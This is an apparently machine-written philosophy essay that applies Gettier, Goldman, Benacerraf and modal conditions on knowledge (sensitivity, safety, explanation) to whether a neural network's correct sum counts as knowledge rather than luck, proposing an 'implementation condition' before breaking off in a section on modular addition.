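# Causal theories of knowledge and correct answers about mathematical truths

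## Why a fact about numbers cannot cause a belief

A causal theory of knowledge says that a person knows a fact only if the fact has a suitable causal connection to the person's belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version in 1967. The theory suits things people see, remember or hear about from others. For example, a tree in the garden causes the belief that there is a tree in the garden. Mathematics is harder to fit into the theory because, on the usual view, numbers are abstract. They have no location, never change and have no effects, so on this view the fact that 36 + 59 = 95 cannot have caused anyone to believe it. Paul Benacerraf turned this into a general problem about mathematical knowledge in 1973.

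The same difficulty arises for artificial neural networks, programs that learn a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. A network that outputs 95 for the inputs 36 and 59 may have added them, stored that one sum, or produced the right number by accident. For a question about the physical world, an investigator could ask whether the fact helped produce the answer. That test is unavailable for a sum, so something else has to separate these cases. Perhaps an answer is more than luck if the network runs a procedure that someone can prove correct. Whether running such a procedure can replace a causal connection depends on why causal theories required that connection.

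### Justified, true and still not knowledge

Before 1963 the usual definition of knowledge was justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated this definition as three conditions: a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. He then argued that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know that P.

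The argument needs two assumptions that are hard to deny. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, sees that Q follows deductively from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q.

Suppose Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a ride in one. Smith has another friend, Brown, and no idea where Brown is. Smith picks three towns at random, Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and for each one forms the statement that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in that town. An "or" statement is true if at least one half of it is, so all three follow from the belief about the Ford, and Smith accepts them. In fact Jones owns no Ford and is driving a rented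 car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's statement about Barcelona is therefore true, and Smith has good reasons for believing it, but hardly anyone would say that Smith knows it.

Philosophers call this kind of accident epistemic luck, which means being right by chance in a way that keeps a true belief from being knowledge. Smith's evidence concerns a car, but the statement is true because of where Brown is. In Gettier's other case, Smith counts ten coins in Jones's pocket, expects Jones to get a certain job, and concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job himself and happens to have ten coins too, so Gettier described the belief as true in virtue of coins that Smith never counted. The later technical term is truth-maker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) defines as that in virtue of which a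 statement is true. The truth-maker of the Barcelona statement is Brown's being in Barcelona.

### Goldman's causal repair

According to Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Smith's belief lacks a causal connection to Brown's being in Barcelona. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, we might well say that Smith knew. Smith would also have known if Jones had owned the Ford and had shown this by offering the ride. The truth-maker condition is the general requirement that a belief be causally connected to its truth-maker.

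In Goldman's main example, a mountain erupts and leaves lava around the countryside. Centuries later, S sees the solidified lava and, using background beliefs about how lava forms, concludes that the mountain once erupted. S knows this because the eruption produced the lava, the lava produced the perception, and the perception led to the belief. In a second version, someone removes all the lava after the eruption. A century later, a man who has never heard of the eruption puts lava there to make the place look volcanic. S finds this lava and reasons exactly as before. The belief is true and as well supported as in the first version, and nothing in S's mind differs between the two cases. But Goldman denies that S knows, because no causal chain now leads from the eruption to the belief.

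An unbroken causal chain is still not enough for knowledge. Goldman imagines a reporter who observes an event and files a story, which the newspaper misprints so that it denies the event. A reader overlooks the word "not" and correctly believes that the event happened. The event caused the belief, but through two errors that cancelled out. *An Application in Epistemology*, a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker (2021), gives a cruder example in which a fall scrambles someone's brain and produces many wild beliefs, including the belief that they have just hit their head. Goldman therefore adds that knowledge by inference requires the knower to reconstruct the important links of the chain correctly, using inferences that the evidence supports. His final analysis counts perception, memory, correctly reconstructed chains and combinations of these as "appropriate" connections, and leaves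 the list open.

Monday's events cannot cause Sunday's beliefs, but Goldman's theory still allows knowledge of the future, because a fact and a belief can be connected by a common cause. Suppose that on Sunday T tells S of an intention to go downtown on Monday, S believes that T will go, and on Monday T goes. S knew, because T's intention caused both the trip and S's belief. If T had changed plans on Monday and kidnappers had then forced T downtown at gunpoint, S's belief would still have been true, but S would not have known, because the intention would not have caused the trip. This condition might seem to count far too much as knowledge, since the Big Bang is presumably a common cause of nearly everything. As Berker points out, Goldman can reply that hardly anyone has reconstructed even a fraction of the links from the Big Bang to their own beliefs.

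The common-cause pattern does not accommodate arithmetic, even though it drops the requirement that the known fact have effects. It still requires the fact and the belief to share a cause, as T's trip and the belief about it did, and nothing caused 36 + 59 to equal 95.

Goldman's analysis is in one respect easier to satisfy than a popular reading of the old definition, because it does not require the knower to be able to state any grounds. Someone who learned from an encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809, and has since forgotten the encyclopedia, still knows the date, because memory preserves the causal connection. This matters for machines because, if knowledge always required a stated justification, a network that outputs only a number could not know the answer, whatever had happened inside it.

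### The restriction to empirical knowledge

Goldman limits his theory to empirical knowledge, so it does not cover arithmetic. He says on the paper's first page that "the traditional analysis is adequate for knowledge of nonempirical truths", but does not argue for this. Barton (2023), in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, suggests a possible reason: if mathematical justification means having a proof from axioms, and if the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth, then a justified mathematical belief cannot be true by luck.

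But Gettier cases can also be built with mathematical statements. Bernecker, in *On the Metaphysics of Knowledge*, describes Peter, who has excellent but misleading evidence that a colleague called Nogot owns a Ford, and who infers that either Nogot owns a Ford or the 100th prime number is 541. The second half is true, but Peter merely guessed it. The whole statement is necessarily true because its second half is, yet Peter does not know it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a purely mathematical version. Fred follows a complicated proof of a supposed theorem P in a lecture and misses a subtle error, and P is in fact false. Fred then infers "P or Q", where Q is some mathematical truth that he has no reason to believe.

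There is also a real case from mathematics. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, wrote a paper in 1992–93 that he and others later built on. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars. In 1999–2000, while a colleague was checking every step of his lectures, Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was wrong and could not be fixed. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument came out in 2006. According to Barton, those who relied on the results in the meantime had justified true beliefs but were lucky that the results held.

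One can resist this by insisting that only a genuine proof justifies a belief. Then nobody who trusted the flawed lemma was justified, and Gettier's problem does not arise. Barton thinks that this strict notion and a more forgiving one are both useful. The strict notion seems a poor fit for most of the mathematics people learn, which comes from arguments that competent readers have checked but could have got wrong. It is a worse fit for a network that outputs a sum without a proof. Goldman's restriction therefore does not solve the problem, because correct answers in arithmetic can also be lucky, and the causal theory was never meant to deal with them.

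Bernecker proposes a looser truth-maker condition. The states of affairs that a person's reasons refer to must be identical with the truth-maker, causally related to it, or grounded in it (that is, hold in virtue of it). This accommodates mathematics more easily than a purely causal condition does. But Bernecker admits that a necessary truth may have no particular state of affairs as its truth-maker, since it is true whatever the facts are, and the condition then cannot be applied. *Truthmaker Theory Does Not Solve The Gettier Problem* (2014) disputes the whole approach, including Bernecker's version.

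### Benacerraf's argument

Where Goldman held back, Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, applied a causal condition to knowledge in general. The argument runs as follows.

1. Mathematical sentences should be read like other sentences. "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" appear to have the same form. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The sentence about cities is true because certain cities stand in a certain relation to the thing that "New York" names. So the sentence about numbers is true because certain numbers stand in a certain relation to the thing that "17" names.
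2. To know that a sentence is true, a person must stand in some causal relation to the things it is about. For Hermione to know that the black object she is holding is a truffle, its being a truffle must figure in the explanation of why she believes it.
3. Numbers, as people normally conceive of them, cause nothing.
4. So nobody could know any truth about numbers, and "36 + 59 = 95" is such a truth.

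Benacerraf did not accept the conclusion that people have no mathematical knowledge. People plainly know some arithmetic, so the argument shows that something is wrong with its combined assumptions, though the paper offers no solution. He complained that philosophers have a good account of mathematical truth and a good account of knowledge, but that the two do not fit together.

Critics have most often attacked the causal premise. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Eileen Nutting observes that none of the causal theorists Benacerraf cites accepted a causal condition for all knowledge. Benacerraf's condition is also more specific than Goldman's, since it requires contact with the objects a sentence mentions, while Goldman required a connection with a fact. David Lewis reversed the argument, writing that if causal accounts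 are offered as general theories of knowledge, "then mathematics refutes them". Few epistemologists hold the causal theory today. Goldman gave it up in 1976, and others have proposed replacements that do not mention causes.

Penelope Maddy denied that all mathematical objects are cut off from causes. She argued that people perceive sets. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees three eggs also sees a three-membered set, located where the eggs are. This may explain how people know small sums. It is harder to see how it would explain knowledge of the sum of two forty-digit numbers, since nobody will ever encounter collections that large, yet people and machines add such numbers without trouble.

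Even without the causal premise, something has to connect a belief about numbers to the facts about numbers, or a true belief will look like a coincidence. Hartry Field later restated the problem without the word "knowledge", as a demand to explain the match between beliefs and facts. The logician Kurt Gödel had proposed that the connection is a mathematical intuition that resembles sense perception. Benacerraf replied that we have at least the start of an account of how perception connects us with its objects, but no such account for intuition. Gödel had also noted that some consequences of abstract axioms can be checked by computing with particular numbers. Benacerraf answered that someone still has to explain how we know the results of computation, if those results are about numbers. This answer bears directly on neural networks, because on this view one has to explain what a person's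 or a machine's calculation has to do with the numbers, beyond pointing out that it took place.

### Why provability will not do as truth

Benacerraf calls views that explain mathematical truth by the arrangement of symbols "combinatorial". On one such view, "36 + 59 = 95" is true simply because it can be derived from the axioms of arithmetic by the accepted rules. People can write down and check derivations, so there would be no mystery about how they know the sum is correct. Benacerraf grants that combinatorial views make mathematical knowledge easy to understand, but the objection is that the property they explain is not truth.

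Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system that has a listable set of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. If every arithmetical sentence is true or false, then some truths are unprovable in that system. This hardly affects ordinary addition, since the standard axioms prove every true sum and, if they are consistent, no false one.

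Benacerraf's deeper objection does apply to sums. Being derivable may well guarantee that a sentence is true, but that claim needs support from an account of what the sentence is about. If someone labelled every sentence with an even number of horseshoes (an old logical symbol for "if ... then") "true", nobody would learn from the labels what truth is. Calling the axioms conventions has the same problem, because a set of conventions can be inconsistent, and even a consistent set need not be true. Bertrand Russell compared postulating what one wants to theft rather than honest toil. Benacerraf replies that this comparison is too generous, because a thief at least gets what he wanted, whereas postulating axioms does not make them true.

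For a sum, "the rules yield 95" and "the sum is 95" are different statements, and it takes an argument to get from the first to the second. Logicians supply such arguments for formal systems with soundness theorems, which show that whatever a system proves is true under the intended reading. An algorithm for addition likewise needs a proof that its output always equals the sum of its inputs. Given that proof, an output of 95 establishes that the sum is 95, at least for anyone who already trusts the mathematics used in the proof.

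### A way out in Goldman's own text

Goldman proposed that if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is also a cause of z. This principle might seem to bring arithmetic back under the causal theory. He needed it for general statements. Suppose S knows that someone in the office owns a Ford because S has encountered a particular colleague and a particular car. It is odd to say that the general fact caused anything. But the colleague's owning a Ford causes S's belief, and the general fact is logically related to it, so under Goldman's principle the general fact is a cause too.

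Someone could apply Goldman's principle to a sum. A person puts 36 pebbles together with 59 more, counts them all, and comes to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. The pebbles caused the belief. If the arithmetical fact is logically related to the fact about the pebbles, then by the principle it caused the belief too, so the abstractness of numbers is not a problem.

Berker shows that the principle counts too many facts as causes. "Logically related" could mean that x entails y. Let x be the fact that I dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many primes, y the fact that I dropped the chalk, and z the fact that the chalk broke. Then x entails y, and y caused z, so the principle makes a fact about primes part of the cause of the chalk breaking. "Logically related" could also mean that y entails x, which is the reading Goldman needs for the office example. In Berker's counterexample to this reading,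 dropping a piece of chalk called Chalky entails that the set whose only member is Chalky exists, but the set's existence did not cause Chalky to break.

The reading on which y entails x is even worse for arithmetic. In classical logic every statement entails every necessary truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for attempts to define truth-makers by entailment, on which the leftovers in a refrigerator would make it true that 2 + 2 = 4. If x is a true sum, it becomes a cause of everything that has a cause. The fact that 36 + 59 = 95 would then have caused the beliefs of both the pupil who added and the pupil who guessed. Goldman could still deny that the guesser knows the sum, because he also requires warranted inferences. But the causal condition would play no part in distinguishing the two pupils.

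Berker's repair replaces entailment with grounding, so that someone in the room owns a dog because Ellie is in the room and owns one. This gives a more believable account of general facts but leaves a familiar choice for pure arithmetic. Either perception is the only point of contact between minds and facts, and everything else must be built up from it, or intuition is another, and Benacerraf's question to Gödel still needs an answer.

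### What happens inside a neural network

A neural network is a large formula. It combines input numbers with other numbers, called weights, to produce more numbers, called internal activations. It repeats this process on the activations until the last round produces a score for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

A toy network can add two numbers, a and b, using one internal activation, h = w₁a + w₂b, where both weights equal 1. It scores each candidate answer n as 2nh − n², which equals h² − (h − n)² and is therefore highest when n equals h. For 36 and 59, the activation is 95. The candidate 95 scores 9,025, while 94 and 96 each score 9,024, so the network outputs 95. Real networks have thousands of activations or many more, arranged in layers, and apply a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

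A real network gets its weights through training rather than having them set by hand. The weights usually start out random, and the outputs are worthless. The training examples here are pairs of numbers labelled with their correct sums. For each batch of examples, a program measures how far the scores favour wrong answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network gives the right answers on the training examples, and often on pairs it was not trained on.

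This process is entirely causal. The labels change the weights, which together with the inputs determine the output. Goldman described knowledge from testimony as a similar causal chain, in which a fact causes a witness to perceive it, the witness reports it, and the hearer believes the report. For a sum, the first link is missing. The causal history of the label "95" goes back to a calculation by a person or a computer, but not to the number itself.

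Every activation in a network is a number in a computer's memory, which a researcher can read and can also overwrite in the middle of a run. When the toy network adds 12 and 30, its activation is 42. If a researcher then runs it on 36 and 59 but replaces the activation of 95 with 42 before the scores are computed, the output changes to 42. This shows that the output depends on that activation and follows its value. A network that had merely stored its answers would contain nothing that behaved like this across all inputs, even if its outputs on the stored sums were the same. In a real network the activations are unlabeled, and finding the ones that matter is most of the work. Goldman conceded that it may be difficult or even impossible to find out whether a person's belief has the right causal connection to the fact. With a network, a researcher can at least rerun the computation as often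 as needed, changing one number at a time.

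## Choose the condition that replaces causation

Suppose someone wants to know what 36 + 59 is, spins a wheel marked with the whole numbers from 0 to 198, and believes whatever number comes up. The wheel stops at 95. The guesser has a true belief but does not know the sum. The condition that replaces causation must keep this belief from counting as knowledge without excluding the belief of someone who adds the two numbers correctly. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that do not mention causes, but they devised most of them for facts that could have been otherwise, and on the usual view sums could not have been.

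### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. Robert Nozick made this a condition for knowledge in 1981. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the example of a person who knows that there is a tree in the garden because they would not believe it if nobody had planted one. The condition still requires the belief to depend on the fact, but the dependence no longer has to be causal.

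The definition of sensitivity has to mention the method behind the belief. Suppose a grandmother knows that her grandson is well because she can see him. Had he been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) takes this case from Nozick and accordingly defines a belief that P as sensitive if and only if, had P been false, we would not still have believed P using the method we actually used.

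On the standard account, "if P had been false, Q would have been true" means that Q is true in the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) that are most like ours among those where P is false. But 36 + 59 is 95 in every possible world. So "if 36 + 59 had not been 95, the guesser would not have believed that it was" counts as true, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" counts as true of a room without unicorns. The guesser's belief is therefore sensitive, and so is every other true belief about a sum.

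David Lewis accepted this result in 1986. *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane 2016) quotes his remark that for a necessary truth, "believing that so-and-so is an infallible method of being right", however the belief came about. Lewis is right about the method as he describes it, but his description already specifies the correct answer. The guesser's method was to believe whatever answer the wheel gave, and that method usually gives wrong answers.

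One could reject the standard account instead. Field argued in 1989 that people can say sensible things about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. His example is the axiom of choice, the principle that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one member from each. If it were false, the sizes of some infinite sets could not be compared. The Banach–Tarski theorem would also fail, so a solid ball could not be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together again as two balls of the original size. These claims seem true because of the axiom's content, and not merely because there is no world in which it is false.

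If Field is right, it makes sense to ask what the guesser would have believed had 36 + 59 been 96. The wheel would presumably still have stopped at 95, so the belief is not sensitive, which is the right verdict. But a pocket calculator would presumably still have shown 95 too, since its circuits respond to voltages and not to numbers. Field considered replying to this kind of worry that if the laws of physics contain mathematics, different mathematical facts would have different physical consequences. He doubted that this reply covers much, because science applies relatively little of mathematics, though it certainly applies two-digit sums. The bigger problem is that a change in arithmetic that altered the calculator's output might also alter where the wheel stops, and nobody knows how to work out either effect.

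Clarke-Doane adds that ordinary beliefs would fail this stricter test too. If, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a car did not make up a car, people would still have believed that they did. If knowledge required this kind of sensitivity, it seems nobody could know that they were sitting in a car.

### Safety

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have reached a false belief by the same method. A belief can be unsafe because the fact could easily have been different while the person still believed the same thing, or because the person could easily have believed something false instead. The correct answer to a sum could not have been different, so only the second possibility matters here. Whether the belief is safe then depends on which other beliefs count as ones the person could easily have reached by the same method.

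On the narrowest version of the safety condition, a belief is safe if that same belief is true in all the nearby worlds in which the person holds it by the same method. The belief that 36 + 59 = 95 is true in every world, so it is safe. Hirvelä (2019) illustrates the problem in *Global Safety* with Paige, who types 12 × 13 into a calculator that, unknown to her, is producing numbers at random. It shows the correct answer, 156. Paige's belief is safe in this narrow sense, but she does not know the product.

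The philosopher Duncan Pritchard at first avoided the problem by applying safety only to truths that could have been false. Hirvelä replies that some of those truths raise the same problem. For example, Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Evolution has made every frog in the area green, and no other frogs could easily have got there. The frog is brown only in distant possible worlds, so Fred's belief is as safe as Paige's, and for an equally bad reason.

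The usual repair is to consider other answers that the method could easily have produced. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine people who calculate tips by unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. With those rules, they could not easily have gone wrong about that tip, but could easily have gone wrong about a similar one. So our belief that P counts as safe if and only if we could not easily have had a false belief about any proposition similar enough to P, using the method we used for P. The guesser fails this test, since 198 of the 199 numbers on the wheel would have produced a false belief.

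*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes a simpler class, the answers to the same question. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to that question. This condition gives the right result for the guesser and Paige, but not for someone who relies on a calculator whose display has frozen at 95. That person could not easily have got any other answer to "What is 36 + 59?", but would also have got 95 for 12 + 30. The class therefore has to include answers to other sums.

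It is hard to say which cases count as similar. Suppose a device adds each column of digits but drops every carry. It correctly gives 87 for 36 + 51, but it gives 85 for 36 + 59 instead of 95. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, it is right only about the 3,025 that need no carrying. Its answer of 87 was safe if only sums without carrying count as similar, but unsafe if all 10,000 do. Nothing in how the device works determines which class is the right one.

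Hirvelä discusses the same difficulty with thermometers. Tom picks one at random from a box and correctly reads his temperature, but it is the only one in the box that works. He could easily have gone wrong if his method was to use a thermometer from the box, but not if it was to use that particular thermometer. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every act of forming a belief is an instance of many methods, some narrow and some broad, and the verdict can depend on which method we consider. To solve this, Hirvelä restricts the class by the intellectual skill that the person uses and the subject of the person's inquiry. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful account of "similar enough", and think that any serious theory of knowledge will face some version of the problem.

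Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, objects to the whole repair, partly because some methods can produce only one belief, which leaves no similar beliefs to check. That is a fair point about the definition, but the frozen calculator also has only one output, and nobody would trust it. It would pass the test if we weren't allowed to consider other inputs.

### Explanation and grounding

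Sensitivity and safety are patterns across possible worlds, and neither is defined by what produces the pattern. One could instead require that a belief's truth help explain why the person holds it. This requirement is weaker than a causal one, because something that causes nothing might still be part of an explanation.

If the mathematical truth only has to appear somewhere in the explanation of the belief, though, everyone meets the requirement. Mark Steiner argued in 1973 that something causes our mathematical beliefs, and that any causal theory that explains them will contain the axioms of number theory, as other theories do. This applies to the guesser too, because a physicist explaining why the wheel stopped at 95 would need arithmetic as well as the wheel's speed and friction.

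Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, propose a stricter test, adapted from the philosopher Michael Strevens. They start with everything that helps explain the belief and remove detail until removing any more would make the explanation fail. The person knows only if the truth of the belief is part of what remains. The guesser fails this test. The guesser believed the answer was 95 because the wheel stopped there, and the sum of 36 and 59 doesn't help explain the stop or the belief.

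It is less clear that people who add correctly meet the condition. For 2 + 2 = 4, Bogardus and Perrin appeal to rational intuition, which they describe as direct contact with the fact. A referee objected that the fact is causally inert, so people would have believed the same thing whatever 2 + 2 was. They reply that people would have noticed the difference. They still have to answer Benacerraf's question to Gödel about how such contact works, and their appeal to intuition does not explain how a calculator could meet the condition. For longer reasoning, they hold that a sound argument lets a person "see" its conclusion, much as someone who puts a jigsaw together can see the picture.

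Davies (2025) tests this account on a calculation in *Consequences of Explanationism*. Jones buys something for $7, sells it for $8, buys it back for $9 and sells it again for $10. Smith knows all this, works out that −7 + 8 = 1, that 1 − 9 = −8 and that −8 + 10 = 2, and concludes that Jones made $2. Smith knows how much Jones made, but believes it because of the calculation, not because Jones made $2. Davies then asks what "seeing" the conclusion could be. If it is the same as knowing the conclusion, it cannot explain how Smith came to believe it. If it is the act of concluding, the fact that Jones made $2 explains that act no better than it explained the belief. If it is something else, the only reason to think it exists is that the theory doesn't work without it. Bogardus and Perrin defended their view again in 2023 against other critics, but Davies's argument looks right for calculations.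 Smith knows the answer because Smith reasoned correctly from known facts.

In one sense, a working calculator still shows 95 because 36 + 59 = 95. The device outputs the sum of its inputs, the inputs were 36 and 59, and their sum is 95. This is a good explanation, and it fails without the sum. Someone could also explain the output circuit by circuit without mentioning the sum, but as Davies points out, Strevens allows a fact to have more than one minimal explanation, and the sum only has to appear in one of them. So perhaps the calculator meets the condition after all. But this explanation relies on the premise that the device outputs the sum of its inputs. Establishing that premise requires finding out what procedure the device follows and proving that the procedure always gives the sum.

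In *An Application in Epistemology*, Berker repairs Goldman's theory by letting the chain between a belief and a fact include grounding as well as causation. For example, the hemlock caused Socrates' death, which grounded Xanthippe's being a widow. On this "becausal" theory, S knows that p if and only if an appropriate chain of such links connects S's belief with the fact that p. This might work for ethics, because the fact that an act promotes survival may both cause people to judge it good and ground its being good. The judgment and the moral fact would then have a common source.

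No physical fact could play this role for a sum, since 36 + 59 would be 95 whatever the physical facts were. Berker suggests that a person can learn a moral fact that nothing grounds by inferring it from a known fact that partly depends on it. In arithmetic, the person who counted pebbles would infer the sum from the count it helps to explain. This condition excludes the guesser, but it also excludes a calculator and most people who add on paper, unless someone can trace their procedure back to counting.

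### The stuck machine

Clarke-Doane thinks that the lack of an explanatory connection is not in itself a reason to give up a belief. His target is Field's restatement of Benacerraf's problem, known as the reliability challenge. Field held that if the match between mathematical beliefs and facts seems impossible in principle to explain, this tends to undermine the beliefs. (Evidence undermines a belief if it takes away the justification for it without being evidence that it is false.)

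Clarke-Doane answers with a principle called Modal Security: information undermines all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. For example, learning that a pill gave us random beliefs about some subject undermines those beliefs, because they could easily have been different, and so false. But basic mathematical truths could not have been different, and evolution may have made our basic mathematical beliefs inevitable. If so, these beliefs are sensitive and safe, and Modal Security implies that Field's challenge does not undermine them.

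The strongest apparent counterexample involves a machine that labels sentences of logic "validity" or "invalidity". A valid sentence is true under every interpretation of its non-logical words, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". Independent checks have confirmed all the machine's outputs except the last five, which are all "validity". We believe these five outputs and have no other beliefs about which sentences are valid. Then a trusted source tells us that the machine was stuck for the last five.

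Surely we should now give up the five beliefs. But the news is not evidence that any of the sentences is invalid. It also gives us no reason to think that the beliefs are insensitive, since a valid sentence could not have been invalid, or that the machine could easily have classified those sentences as invalid, since a stuck machine could not have done so. The news therefore seems to undermine the beliefs without giving us reason to doubt their sensitivity or safety, which is impossible according to Modal Security.

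Clarke-Doane replies that the beliefs are unsafe once we consider other sentences too. The machine could easily have had an invalid sentence in front of it at the end, and would have called that one valid too. We could therefore easily have had false beliefs about validity, even though we could not easily have been wrong about those five sentences. This reply resembles judging the guesser over other sums and has the same weakness. It has to treat beliefs about validity as a kind without treating "the last belief we got from the machine" as one. Clarke-Doane concedes that without a principled reason for this, Modal Security may not be viable.

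The reply also depends on how the machine gets its sentences. Suppose the manufacturer fixed the list permanently, so that no invalid sentence could easily have come up at the end. According to Clarke-Doane, it is then hard to see how the news could undermine our beliefs. But it still seems to undermine them. We trusted the machine because we thought it tested each sentence, and it did not test the last five.

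Bogardus and Perrin attack the principle with a case in which an unsafe belief amounts to knowledge. The world's most accurate clock has a delicate radiation sensor, and someone has left a radioactive isotope next to it. The isotope could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. It has not decayed when Smith reads the clock at 8:22, so the clock is working normally. Had she looked a minute earlier or later, she might well have found it frozen and still believed that it was 8:22. Her belief is neither safe nor sensitive, but she seems to know the time. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, also find some versions of the principle too strong, because those versions cannot accommodate clear cases of undermining.

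A defender of safety could say that reading a frozen clock is a different method from reading a working one, so the nearby errors do not count. That seems reasonable, but it makes the safety of Smith's belief depend on whether the clock was working, so one might as well require a working clock directly.

### The implementation condition

For a calculation, "actually working" can have an exact meaning. An answer meets the implementation condition if there is an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) and a stated range of inputs such that:

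1. the algorithm provably gives the correct output for every input in the range;
2. the system runs the algorithm on every input in the range;
3. this particular answer came from running it.

Together these requirements link the answer to the sum without the sum having to cause anything. A proof connects the procedure to the numbers by showing that it outputs the correct sum for any inputs in the range, and the inputs and the procedure's steps cause the answer. The proof at least partly answers Benacerraf's question about what a calculation has to do with numbers.

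Without the third clause, a clerk could meet the condition by adding 36 and 59 correctly, ignoring the result and reporting what the wheel shows. The clerk would have run a correct algorithm, but the answer would not have come from it. If all three clauses hold, the system could not have given a wrong answer to this sum or any other in the range while it was running the algorithm. The answer is then safe over a whole class of sums, and the proof explains why. Like Smith's clock, an adder that is about to break still meets the condition for the answers it gives while it works.

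Choosing the range raises the same difficulty as choosing the class. "Always say 95" is a correct algorithm if the range contains only the pair 36 and 59, so the frozen calculator meets the condition on that range. The task should therefore set the range. If people use a calculator to add any two numbers up to 99, the range has to include all of those pairs, which rules out the frozen display and the device that drops carries. The logic machine's task is to tell valid sentences from invalid ones, so its range has to include both, even if the manufacturer fixed the list. People still have to decide what the task is, and they may disagree. But the range is part of the claim, so a claim about one pair of numbers cannot be mistaken for a claim about addition.

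A lookup table that stores the sums of all pairs up to 99 also runs an algorithm: find the entry for the two inputs and output it. Someone can prove this correct by checking all 10,000 entries. The table then meets the condition for those pairs, which seems right, since a person who remembers that 7 × 8 = 56 is not guessing. It does not meet the condition for larger numbers. (If someone had filled in the table by spinning a wheel and got every entry right, there would be luck in how the table came to be correct, but not in how it produces its answers.)

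The correctness proof itself uses arithmetic, so it assumes some of the knowledge it is supposed to explain and would not persuade someone who doubted all of arithmetic. It can still answer Field's challenge, which, as Clarke-Doane emphasises, is to explain how our mathematical beliefs come to match the facts, granting that they are true. Similarly, biologists explain why eyesight is reliable using evidence they gathered with their eyes, and nobody thinks this makes the explanation worthless.

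The system does not have to know the proof. Balaguer (1995), in *A Platonist Epistemology*, distinguishes an externalist account of reliability, which explains why a person's methods are reliable, from an internalist one, which also explains how the person knows that they are. He argues that Benacerraf's problem calls only for an externalist account, because sense perception gives us nothing more for physical objects. If he is right, a pupil who carries digits by rote, or a network, can get an answer right without luck as long as the method is correct.

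The condition concerns only luck. A network may have no beliefs, and running a correct algorithm may not justify any beliefs it does have. Davies gives an example of an inference that is reliable but unjustified. A mother thinks that people with yellow eyes are probably demons and that all demons have scurvy. Her son has yellow eyes because he has scurvy, and she correctly concludes that he has it. She would reliably infer scurvy from yellow eyes, but Davies denies that she knows her son has it. Similarly, an addition algorithm with two mistakes that always cancel out would still be provably correct. If someone who used it for bad reasons did not know the sum, the problem would be their reasons, since the answer was bound to be right.

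The condition is also not necessary for knowledge. Someone can learn the answer to a sum from a good teacher without calculating anything. A careful person who slips once in a few hundred sums does not run a correct algorithm on the whole range, but still knows most of the answers. The claim is only that an answer that meets the condition, on a range that suits the task, is not right by luck.

The verdicts below are for the answer 95 to 36 + 59, and "passes" means that the answer does not count as lucky under a given condition. The stuck machine is the calculator frozen at 95, and the lookup table holds the correct sums of all pairs up to 99.

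| Condition | Guesser | Stuck machine | Lookup table | Working adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, standard account | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity, if false arithmetic makes sense | Presumably fails | Presumably fails | Disputed | Disputed |
| Safety, this belief only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Safety, all sums up to 99 + 99 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
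| Explanation, arithmetic appears somewhere | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Explanation, held because it is true | Fails | Fails | Depends on where the entries came from | Disputed |
| Grounding or causation | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the entries trace back to counting | Fails unless the procedure traces back to counting |
| Implementation, all sums up to 99 + 99 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

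## Write down the candidate algorithms and prove them correct

The implementation condition requires an algorithm and a proof that it works. Researchers have come closest to supplying both for modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, where both numbers are between 0 and p − 1. Hours on a 12-hour clock add this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, a common choice in experiments, 36 + 59 gives 95, and 80 + 59 gives 26, the remainder when 139 is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a small network can learn the task and a researcher can check every answer.

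### Storing the answers

A network could store the answer to every question. A complete table would meet the implementation condition for the pairs it holds, as the lookup table for sums up to 99 does. A partial table has no answer for the missing pairs.

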